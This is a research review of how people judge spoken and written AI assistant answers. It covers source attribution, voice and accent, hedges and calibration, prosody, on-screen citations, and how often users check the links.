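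That reputation was mixed, with participants rating the two companies about 4 for competence and little more than 2 for likeability on a scale from 1 to 5. A listener who judges an unattributed claim by Amazon's competence learns little about whether that claim came from a good newsroom or a poor website.

People also respond to information about who made a recording. Hebbel-Seeger (2026), in *Voices of Authority?!*, played the same AI-generated educational podcast to 60 people and told two groups different things about its origin. Those who knew it was AI-generated reported less need to check the facts. The study was small and measured what people said they felt, not whether they checked anything or believed false claims. It concerns the near source, because listeners learned who produced the audio but not where its facts came from.

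In a larger experiment, by contrast, 338 participants judged a human, a humanoid robot or a smart speaker that gave either correct or false information, and they rated the human as more trustworthy than either machine. The two results measure different things, so people may consider a machine less trustworthy than a person and still feel little need to check what it tells them. Neither experiment compared a well-known outlet with the assistant quoting it, so neither can show which of the two a listener relies on.

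### Accent and similarity

The assistant's voice can also change how people judge a claim, although it gives no information about the claim's source. In an experiment that adapted Gaiser and Utz's questions, 199 American university students heard eight answers, once each, in synthetic American or British voices and rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 100. They rated correct answers 12.0 points higher than less accurate ones when the voice was American, but only 8.1 points higher when it was British.

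The British voices seem to have made students slightly less sensitive to errors. The evidence is weak, since the difference was barely statistically significant and didn't appear when students rated how believable or authentic the answers were. Students who rarely or never used voice assistants rated answers in British voices 3.7 points higher for accuracy than answers in American ones, while more frequent users rated both about the same. The reaction to an accent may therefore fade as people get used to voice assistants.

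An American experiment found signs that people are less likely to believe a voice whose personality resembles their own. *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth* describes how 401 people heard a voice assistant give false information about COVID-19. The researchers gave the voices an extroverted or introverted personality, partly by changing their pitch, speed and volume. According to a New Jersey Institute of Technology news release, *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests*, 41 of the 108 unvaccinated participants said afterwards that they would get vaccinated, and 25 of those 41 had heard a voice with a personality like their own.

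Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that people listened more carefully to a voice like their own and so noticed the attempt to persuade them. The team had expected a similar voice to make misinformation more believable, and Sundar wants other researchers to repeat the experiment before anyone applies the result. The figures come from about a hundred people and measure intentions to get vaccinated, which may differ from belief in the assistant's particular claims.

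### Why listeners may miss false claims

In *Hearing or Reading*, Utz offers two explanations for why spoken answers seem more credible. A human-like voice makes people feel they are dealing with an intelligent being, so they assume, as they would in conversation, that what they hear is true. Speech is also harder to process, which makes inconsistencies easier to miss. Utz describes an answer that listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then said that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms. People noticed contradictions like this less often when they heard them.

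The ratings of true and false claims help to separate these explanations. In both of Gaiser and Utz's experiments, false claims scored 0.32 points higher in speech than in text, while true claims gained only about 0.1 (using the regression figures for the first experiment). Speech therefore mostly helped false claims, as one would expect if listeners were missing errors. If a pleasant, human-sounding voice simply made everything more believable, true and false claims should have gained by similar amounts.

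Mental load could explain why listeners missed the contradictions, but the evidence is mixed. In the study by Anderl and colleagues, listeners and readers reported no reliable difference in mental effort. Listeners did find the answers somewhat harder to follow, rating their ease of understanding at 5.61 out of 7 in the first experiment, compared with 5.97 for the encyclopedia. Such difficulty usually makes a claim seem less true, so it can't directly explain why listeners believed the claims more. It could still have caused them to miss contradictions, even if they didn't feel they were working harder. Gaiser and Utz didn't measure mental load.

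The idea that a human-like voice adds credibility also has some support. LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025) describes research by Schmitt, who argues that a lifelike voice leads people to overestimate what a system can do. In both of Anderl and colleagues' experiments, people who felt more strongly that they were dealing with an intelligent being found the information more credible. But ChatGPT's typed answers gave people this feeling at least as much as Alexa's voice did. In the first experiment, the average was 3.72 out of 7 for ChatGPT, 3.41 for Alexa and 2.49 for the encyclopedia, so this feeling can't explain why Alexa's answers seemed more credible than ChatGPT's. Anderl and colleagues also warn that they measured these feelings without manipulating them, so something else may have caused the differences in credibility.

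That leaves the habits people bring from conversation. In ordinary talk, people mostly assume that others are telling the truth, and a friend who says a passport takes ten weeks doesn't normally add a reference. These habits would explain why false claims can be more believable in typed chats and forum threads, and why listeners don't mind when an assistant leaves out its source. An assistant that answers in its own voice seems to vouch for the claim. If it names a lifestyle magazine, the listener learns that the claim comes from a less reliable source.

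But conversation doesn't always make people less critical. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) asked 1,811 people how keen they would be to eat at a restaurant. Some saw a Yelp page that listed its hygiene grade as a dash or "Not Reported by Owner". Others heard a phone call in which the restaurant said, "I'm not prepared to share that information." The phone call put people off much more than the page did, and a pause before the refusal put them off further.

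A second experiment, with 905 people, replaced the restaurant's employee with Google Assistant, which said that the owner had decided not to report the grade. Again, people who heard the conversation or read it as a chat were less willing to eat there than people who saw the missing grade on Yelp. The effect was stronger for those who heard it. Both groups were also more likely than the Yelp group to remember that the grade was missing. Gurney and colleagues measured willingness to eat at the restaurant and memory of the omission, not belief in a claim.

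Their results seem to contradict Gaiser and Utz's, where listeners ignored a missing source. But Google Assistant said aloud that the grade was missing, whereas Yoursearch said nothing about where its answers came from. Listeners may react strongly to missing information only when the assistant mentions it. If so, an assistant that said "I don't have a source for this" would make people more cautious than one that didn't mention sources, even though both give the listener the same evidence. Researchers could test this by adding that sentence to Gaiser and Utz's unattributed answers.

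## Do listeners hear hedges and tone of voice as intended?

Besides naming a source, an assistant can hedge, as in "I'm not sure, but a new passport takes about ten weeks". This helps only if the assistant hedges more often when it is wrong and listeners lower their belief by roughly the right amount. Random hedges might make people more cautious in general, but they wouldn't show which answers to doubt.

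The main experiments on AI hedges used written answers, while the best-known research on tone of voice used human speakers, so working out how spoken AI hedges affect listeners requires combining the two.

### Do assistants hedge when they are wrong?

Chatbots have often given wrong answers without hedging. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT answered 67% of questions about news articles incorrectly. It hedged in only 7.5% of its answers and never declined to answer. Even if all the hedged answers were wrong, about eight in nine wrong answers would have had no hedge.

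Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured how well models' hedges match their accuracy. They asked people to rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, trained a small program to reproduce the ratings, and used it to rate the confidence of models' answers to factual questions. The calibration gap in the table below is the average difference between how confident the answers sounded and how often they were right. Separation is the chance that a random right answer sounded more confident than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

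| Question set | Calibration gap, ordinary prompt | Calibration gap, told to hedge | Separation, ordinary prompt | Separation, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| NQ-Open | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| PopQA | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

*Results for GPT-5 mini*

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 mini's wording was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on two of the three question sets. Telling the model to hedge when unsure improved every figure. The separation scores count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so they reflect refusals as well as hedges.

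A model might use "probably" in its own way and still use it consistently, in which case people could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They put each question to a model several times and calculated its confidence in each sentence of an answer:

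confidence = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict the sentence

They then averaged this figure over all the sentences that contained a given hedge, to estimate the confidence it expressed. For example, a model's "probably" might correspond to 80% confidence on one set of questions. On new questions from the same set, these estimates were off by an average of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. On a different set, they were off by 12 to 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 8 to 12. A person who learned how much confidence GPT-5's "probably" expressed in one subject could be badly misled in another.

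The choice of hedge also carried little information. For Qwen3-32B, an open model, the ranking of phrases by confidence was very similar across question sets (a correlation of 0.88). Most of that agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, and the correlation fell to 0.27 without the unhedged sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar drop, from 0.86 to 0.39. With these models, a listener can learn something from whether there is a hedge, but not much from whether it is "probably" or "possibly". Liu and Cohan measured how consistent the models' answers were, which doesn't establish whether they were correct, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

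Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared hedges with models' internal probabilities in seven languages, using 23 versions of open models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. On multiple-choice questions, the internal probabilities were the best guide to accuracy, and the hedges were less well calibrated. On open questions, which are closer to what people ask a voice assistant, both were poorly calibrated, though the hedges did slightly better, with a calibration gap of 0.49 compared with 0.54 for the internal probabilities. A designer therefore can't always correct a bad hedge by using the model's internal probability instead.

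### What "I'm not sure, but" does to readers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how people respond to hedges. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let everyone use the internet. Three groups also read answers from a fictional search engine, "AI system A", and a fourth group did not. The answers were taken almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were right. One of the three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

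| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Own answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more questions correctly. The effects of impersonal hedges were in the same direction but not statistically significant. People who read first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system, so a company that judged its assistant by how much people wanted to use it might remove the hedges that helped users most.

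Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to be hedged. The hedges still helped, because people relied too heavily on a system that was wrong half the time. When the AI was wrong, only 33.0% of people who saw its answers without hedges got the question right, compared with 64.7% of those who had no AI.

An exploratory analysis shows what each kind of hedge gained and cost:

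| Hedge | AI's answer | Correct without hedge | Correct with hedge | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | Wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | +8.4 |
| First-person | Right | 92.2% | 89.2% | −3.0 |
| Impersonal | Wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% | +15.2 |
| Impersonal | Right | 94.8% | 83.1% | −11.7 |

*Share of participants' own answers that were correct*

If these estimates are roughly right, a first-person hedge is worth adding only when the answer has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong (3.0 divided by 3.0 + 8.4). For an impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%. The imaginary assistant draws half its claims from an official site that is wrong 5% of the time and half from a forum that is wrong 50% of the time. A first-person hedge would raise accuracy by 2.7 points on the forum's claims and lower it by 2.4 points on the official site's, so hedging every claim would barely change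 overall accuracy. As assistants become more accurate, they have to choose more carefully which answers to hedge.

The table also complicates the idea that first-person wording works better. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones. In the first-person group, the drop was smaller, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and not statistically reliable. But when the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. So "I'm not sure" may have made people warier of the whole system, while "it's not clear" may have mainly affected their view of the answer it introduced. Kim and colleagues did not test this difference directly. If it is real, impersonal hedges would be the better choice for an assistant that can identify which of its answers are doubtful.

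People who saw first-person hedges were also more likely to attribute the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal hedges). Readers of impersonal hedges more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting information. Wording could therefore help show whether the office or the assistant is unsure in "According to the passport office, it's probably six weeks". An assistant that doubts its own reading of the page could say "I'm not sure I've read this correctly", since "it's not clear" suggests that the office's information is uncertain. A few participants suspected that the system hedged to avoid blame or to seem more human, which would give them less reason to doubt the answer.

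### Doubting an answer without being able to check it

Part of the benefit in that experiment probably came from people checking the answers. Those in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. One wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google". They were already at a computer with links in front of them, whereas someone who hears the same hedge while cooking may doubt the answer without checking it.

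The experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* suggest that models' ordinary explanations convey very little of the information the models have about their own reliability. In the experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60.

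The researchers then had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose with each step. To estimate the effect of honest hedging, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This only simulated honest hedging, because no participant used a system whose hedges were reliable throughout. People who learned over time that "I am not sure" predicted mistakes might respond to it more strongly.

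In the multiple-choice experiments, matching the hedges to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model's answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. A listener who doubts "ten weeks" but has no other figure is in much the same position. The hedge may still be useful if it stops that person from booking a flight or prompts a search later.

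Longer explanations also made readers more confident without making them better at spotting wrong answers. The separation score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies with only the hedge and the answer, a difference too small to matter. Short spoken replies may give listeners less of this false reassurance.

People rely heavily on the strength of a hedge when they have little other information. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a simulated trivia task in which short phrases introduced the answers. When the phrase was "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 4% of people relied on the answer, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I am sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the small differences mean little.

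Kim and colleagues' participants read a very similar opening and still agreed with about 73% of the hedged answers. Part of the difference comes from the measure, since people who had no AI reached the same answer as the system 58.4% of the time. The medical answers also continued with a fluent explanation and links, which may have restored readers' confidence after the hedge. A voice assistant that says "I'm not sure, but" and then talks smoothly for half a minute might have the same effect on listeners.

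### Confident wording and missed errors

Wording can also affect how closely people examine an answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and others left out a step, contradicted themselves or included a made-up detail. The researchers varied the tone only through word choice, using words like "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "obvious" in the confident one.

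| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people report fewer errors, but it didn't reliably change how much they agreed with the AI or trusted it.

The first column, however, seems to include sound explanations, where reporting an error is a false alarm. People reported an error about 58% of the time on average across the three kinds of flawed explanation. Including the sound explanations lowers the average to about 48%, which is much closer to the figures in the table. If the column does include them, confident wording may partly have made people less willing to report any error, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

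Park and colleagues found that tone had the largest effect when the explanation left out a step. People noticed these omissions only 39.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for contradictions. Spoken answers leave a lot out. The main fault in the sentence about the ten-week passport is the missing date, and the sentence contains no contradiction that a careful listener could catch.

### One word, many probabilities

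Even an assistant that hedged perfectly would have to use words that people understand differently. Ulmer and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, report that people use and interpret "possible" to mean a probability anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, can measure how much such a misreading reduces accuracy. Suppose an assistant says "possibly" only about claims that are true 42% of the time. A listener who takes the word to mean 42% scores 0.244. One who takes it to mean 17% scores 0.306, and one who takes it to mean 89% scores 0.465, far worse than the 0.250 from answering 50% to everything. Each misreading raises the score by the square of the gap between the intended probability and the one the listener understood.

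How people interpret a hedge also depends on the subject. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common. They also read "possible" as more likely when it describes a serious condition such as deafness than when it describes insomnia, even if the two are equally common, perhaps because they assume the speaker is softening bad news. A listener could therefore hear more certainty in an assistant's "possibly" when asking about a frightening symptom than about a minor one, even if the assistant meant the same thing both times.

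Terranova and colleagues asked people to give a range for how confident an AI seemed in each written answer. For English hedges, the average range was 39% to 61%, more than 20 percentage points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the weakest phrases as more confident than English speakers did, while Japanese speakers rated the strongest ones as less confident. These differences are a reason for designers to be careful when translating hedges, but only seven to ten people rated each language, so the figures aren't reliable enough to convert ratings from one language to another.

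Tao and colleagues' ratings varied even more. For each level of confidence, they set an acceptable range of one standard deviation either side of the average given by their most careful raters. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, about 26%, fell inside it. About 68% would have done so if everyone had rated like the careful group and the ratings had followed a bell curve. Some raters were careless and gave 100% confidence to sentences in which the AI refused to answer, but people who half-listen to a smart speaker may be careless too. When Tao and colleagues scored models' hedges, they assumed a reading that many of their own raters did not share.

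Giving a number would only partly narrow the range of interpretations. Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat multiples of five as approximate, and that people who are less comfortable with numbers may misread them. An exact-sounding figure like 52% can also suggest precision that the assistant doesn't have.

### Pitch, pace and pauses

A speaker's voice can also signal doubt. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) played listeners recordings of people answering general-knowledge questions. Listeners thought a speaker was less likely to know the answer when the pitch rose at the end or when the speaker took longer to begin. Brennan and Williams then edited the recordings so that the same answer came after either one second or five, and the shorter pause made the speaker seem more knowledgeable. When the speaker said "I don't know" instead, a long pause had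 the opposite effect, making listeners think the speaker had nearly remembered.

Similar cues affect how honest a person sounds. In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker are associated with a common prosodic signature*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) randomly altered the pitch, loudness and pace of recorded words and asked listeners which version sounded more certain or more honest. The words were made up, so only the voice could affect the answers. Listeners judged certainty and honesty in much the same way, favouring quick speech that was loud at the start and fell in pitch at the end.

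Judging certainty by tone of voice is reasonable with human speakers, whose voices often change when they are unsure. A synthetic voice can sound confident however doubtful the answer is. In the rebuilt ChatGPT Voice, the model that speaks can convey doubt about a search result only if the model that did the search passes that doubt on.

A hedge in a confident voice gives the listener conflicting signals. Jiang and Pell (2016) created such conflicts by following an opening phrase that expressed confidence or doubt with a statement in a voice that expressed the opposite. The mismatch changed how confident the speaker seemed, so listeners were not relying on the opening words alone. Like the other two experiments on voice, this one used human recordings and measured impressions of the speaker. It did not measure whether people believed a claim or could tell true claims from false ones.

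The written experiments can't fill that gap, because Kim and colleagues' participants read the hedges, and Park and colleagues list prosody among the things their wording changes could not capture. We can therefore only infer that a smooth, confident voice weakens an assistant's "I'm not sure, but". The human evidence makes this likely, but the effect could be anywhere from trivial to large enough to cancel the hedge. People may also discount the tone of a voice they know is synthetic.

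Spoken hedges may also have less effect than written ones because listeners can miss them. In the study of spoken search results, some listeners did not notice that the clip had named a web address. A hedge is just as short and usually comes at the start, so someone who starts listening at "ten weeks" hears an unhedged claim.

Pauses could mislead listeners in the other direction. In Gurney and colleagues' restaurant experiment, a pause before the refusal put people off further. An assistant may pause for a few seconds because it is searching the web or the connection is slow. If listeners interpret that pause as they would a person's, they will doubt answers the assistant looked up and trust those it gave immediately from memory.

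## Do visible citations in AI answers help people tell true from false?

Researchers have tested on-screen citations far more often than spoken source names. A citation on a screen can make an answer look well researched, even to people who never open the link, and this can make a false claim more believable as easily as a true one. The link also lets readers check the claim against the source, but this can help them tell true from false only if they open the page and it is reliable. When a voice assistant has no screen, naming a source can only make the answer seem well researched, because the listener has no link to open.

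In all the studies below, people read written answers and did not hear spoken ones. The answers came from an AI, or researchers presented them as an AI's.

### Trust in answers with citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a website ten questions of their choice. ChatGPT answered each one in up to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw no citations, one or five. The citations were either relevant (top Google results for the text of the answer) or random (results for other participants' questions). Each citation appeared as a number in brackets and showed its web address only when participants hovered over it. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

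| Citations | Average trust | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

One citation raised trust in the answer by 0.37 points, or about 0.16 standard deviations, and four more raised it almost no further. The study did not measure whether the answers were true or whether participants could tell true answers from false ones.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their evidence is weak. In their regression, relevant citations added 0.39 points to trust, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones. Random citations therefore scored only about 0.13 points higher than no citations, a difference they don't test. They compare answers that had no citations with answers whose random citations someone had checked, and find no reliable difference (7.73 against 7.55).

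The lower trust in answers with random citations is also hard to explain. Random and relevant citations looked the same until someone hovered over them, and people did that for only about one cited answer in ten. If hovering alone caused the 0.27-point gap, it would have to lower trust in the answers people checked by nearly three points, yet the checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. Some of the gap may be chance. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes every difference look more certain than it is.

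A larger experiment gives firmer evidence that bad citations can reassure people. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. The wording of each answer stayed the same, but some participants saw no references, some saw valid ones, and some saw broken, invented ones. References raised people's trust and their willingness to share the answer, and whether the references were real made no detectable difference. The effect was reliable for only three of the nine search topics (jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation policy). The other six included vaccines and climate change. Like Ding and colleagues, Li and Aral measured trust rather than accuracy of judgement.

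One experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* tested source icons that users could not open, which are the visible citations most like a spoken source name. Each of 5,151 American users of generative AI saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer. After correction for multiple comparisons, the icons did not reliably raise trust or perceived accuracy compared with answers that had no indicator.

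The participants were also poor at spotting errors. They rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. The wrong answer about the drug gave a top dose of 7,400 mg a day, about three times the correct maximum.

### Links and correct answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues recorded both what people decided and how they rated the answers. They gave 308 Americans eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web.

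| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (points) | Own answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 47.7% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 51.5% |

*The last two columns are calculated from the published averages*

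The difference column measures a form of discernment. It starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, so Theta's false answers often sounded more plausible than its true ones. Links raised the difference by about 16 points when Theta gave only an answer and by about 8 when it also explained itself. Even so, people with links did little better than chance.

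Links helped both when the AI was wrong and when it was right, unlike the hedges in the earlier medical experiment. Designers could add good links to every answer without first working out which ones are doubtful, as they must with hedges.

This experiment also explains much of why studies of trust and studies of accuracy seem to disagree. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, links reduced agreement with it by ten points. Yet they raised participants' ratings of how well Theta had justified that answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Participants' confidence in their own final answers also rose from 4.92 to 5.43, although only 31.8% of those answers were correct. A researcher who collected only the ratings would have concluded that links made people trust false answers more, even though fewer participants chose those answers.

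The quality of the links matters too. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used links from the search engine Perplexity that were all real, relevant and generally accurate, so people who opened one could discover that Theta was wrong. Ding and colleagues' random links led to unrelated pages, and many of Li and Aral's invented ones led nowhere. The findings are compatible because links of any quality can reassure people who don't open them, but people who open good links can learn that an answer is wrong.

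Opening the links may not have produced the whole benefit. When Theta gave only a wrong answer and links, participants opened at least one link 28% of the time. If the drop in agreement came only from those cases, agreement in them must have fallen from 78% to about 42%. That is plausible for a question that one population figure can settle. According to *When Should I Trust This?*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that people who verified the sources were better at deciding when to rely on the AI, though they still relied on it too much. But participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

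Two other studies suggest that people benefit more when the evidence is easy to reach. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations in a data-analysis chatbot that opened a small window showing the steps and results behind a claim. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, they tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate. A useful citation should do both, although the two results come from separate experiments.

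*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) measured accuracy directly by having people vet AI answers with known errors. Some people got the full source document, some got passages a search tool picked from it, and some got a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with the full document and did about as well. People with the model's explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too heavily and were less accurate. Seeing the evidence itself seems to help people, but not seeing another AI's opinion of it.

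### Errors that readers missed

In other studies, sources made little difference even though readers could open them. Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, had 96 crowd workers rate ten answers each. Each answer had four versions: correct with a valid source, correct with no source, wrong with an invalid source, and wrong with no source. One wrong answer recommended Penedès, a Spanish region that doesn't produce Malbec, to Malbec lovers and linked to a real page about wine tours there.

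Adding a source had no reliable effect on how correct the workers thought an answer was (p = .66) or how confident they were in its accuracy (p = .76). It also did not reliably change the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers (p = .27 for correctness and .58 for confidence), which is the result that matters most for discernment.

Łajewska and colleagues write that workers could not recognise factual errors, but their results table gives p = .014 for the effect of errors on rated correctness, which is significant by the paper's own standard. The workers may have noticed the errors, but the effect was tiny. Because Łajewska and colleagues measured perceived accuracy, their study addresses the question more directly than a study of general trust does. However, their workers only had to give a rating, while Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' participants had to choose yes or no, which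 may have given them more reason to look at the links.

Two of the same researchers, Łajewska and Balog (2026), later tried telling people outright when an answer had no source. In *Trust Me on This*, they showed crowd workers pairs of answers and asked which one they trusted more. One answer drew on relevant passages, and the other had weaker support or none. The workers then saw the same pair again with added information about each answer. For some pairs, this was a list of passages supporting the better answer and a notice that the worse one had "no traceable origin". For others, it was links for individual statements, or a note on how much of the topic the answer covered.

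Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw this information and in 165 afterwards. The study measured trust, but because one answer was better by design, the results also show that trust moved in the right direction. The workers didn't have to investigate anything, because the notice identified the answer that lacked support. Gurney and colleagues' restaurant study was similar in that respect, and people there reacted strongly once Google Assistant said that a hygiene grade was missing.

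The evidence comes from only 21 workers, six of whom made 180 of the 300 comparisons. The workers also judged each pair again right after reading a notice that pointed to the weaker answer, so some may have felt that the researchers expected them to switch.

Łajewska and Balog report that sources built trust for factual questions but not for subjective ones. One worker wrote of a factual question that without citations the numbers "can't be verified", while another wrote of a subjective one, "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". This contrast comes from the workers' comments, not a statistical test, so it is a reasonable guess rather than a finding. If it is right, someone who asks a smart speaker about passport waiting times has more use for a source than someone who asks it to name the best Marvel film.

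### How often people open the links

Much of the benefit probably depends on people checking the sources, and layout somewhat affects how often they do. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, had 394 people use a chatbot to research a short essay on social media regulation, gene editing or universal health care. One group saw no sources. The others saw them in an expandable list, in cards that appeared when they hovered over a citation, in a list under each answer, or in a sidebar next to the text.

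People hovered over sources about 25 times each when the details were always visible, compared with 4 or 5 times when they were hidden. Some of the extra hovering may be accidental, since visible cards take up more of the screen. Clicks were rare in every layout, from 0.32 per person with hover cards to 0.85 with the expandable list. Hover cards show the site's name and a snippet of text, which may have been enough for many people without clicking.

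| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation to see its address | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Opening at least one of three links | 22–28% of answers with links |
| He and Liu | Clicks on a source | 0.07–0.18 per answer |

*The last figure divides clicks per person by the average number of prompts each person wrote*

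The highest rate comes from the study in which people had to answer hard questions and had no other way to look anything up. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, where people asked whatever they liked, 58% of those who saw citations did not hover over any of them across ten answers. Those who did check tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means you stop monitoring them. But this is a correlation, and doubt may have led people to check just as easily as checking led them to doubt. People who found a random citation did not reliably trust later answers less.

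He and Liu measured opinions and self-reported learning, not accuracy. The citation layouts had little effect on how credible or satisfying people found the chatbot. People who saw the list under each answer or the sidebar reported learning less than people with no sources, unless the chatbot cited many sources. The estimated effect turned positive at roughly 25 citations. The sidebar also increased people's agreement with the position they were researching, which would matter if citations can persuade people who don't read them. But this was one barely significant result among 72 coefficients, and policy questions have no correct answer to compare people's views with.

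All these rates come from paid participants in experiments, and people asking questions in daily life may check less. Li and Aral point out that only search companies can run such experiments on their live products, and that they are unlikely to publish the results. People report more checking than the experiments found. *When Should I Trust This?* also reports a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, in which only 39 said they never verified answers and reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common methods named. But one person interviewed for the same project said of clicking on a source, "let's say I'm in a rush. I probably would not want to".

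### What people reply to answers in real conversations

Records of ordinary chats show what people typed after an AI answer, but not who opened a link. Biswas and Lin collected 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message from two public collections of typed conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The latest conversations were from October 2025. A language model sorted the replies into three main groups: checking the answer ("What is your source?"), challenging it by disputing it or offering a correction, and accepting it by carrying on. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers that made a checkable claim and got a relevant reply.

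About 24 answers referred to some authority for every one that included a web address, based on the figures of 31.9% and 1.33% given earlier. The true ratio is probably lower, because when a person reviewed a small sample of the phrases that the software had flagged as attribution, only about two-thirds were, which would bring the ratio down to about 16 to 1. The two features were also almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03), so an answer that mentioned "research" or "experts" was hardly more likely than any other to contain an address that the user could open.

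| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Invoked an authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Included a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggested that the user verify it | 1.23 | 1.24 |

*Ratio of each reply to accepting, relative to answers without the feature (1 means no difference)*

Users questioned answers with any of these features slightly or somewhat more often, after adjustment for the topic, the model, the length of the answer and its place in the conversation. The figures for web addresses come from an analysis with coarser adjustments, because so few answers included a web address. Uncertainty was the only feature in the paper that was reliably tied more closely to checking than to challenging, and the difference was only 6%. The paper therefore provides no good evidence that naming an authority leads people to ask for proof rather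 than argue.

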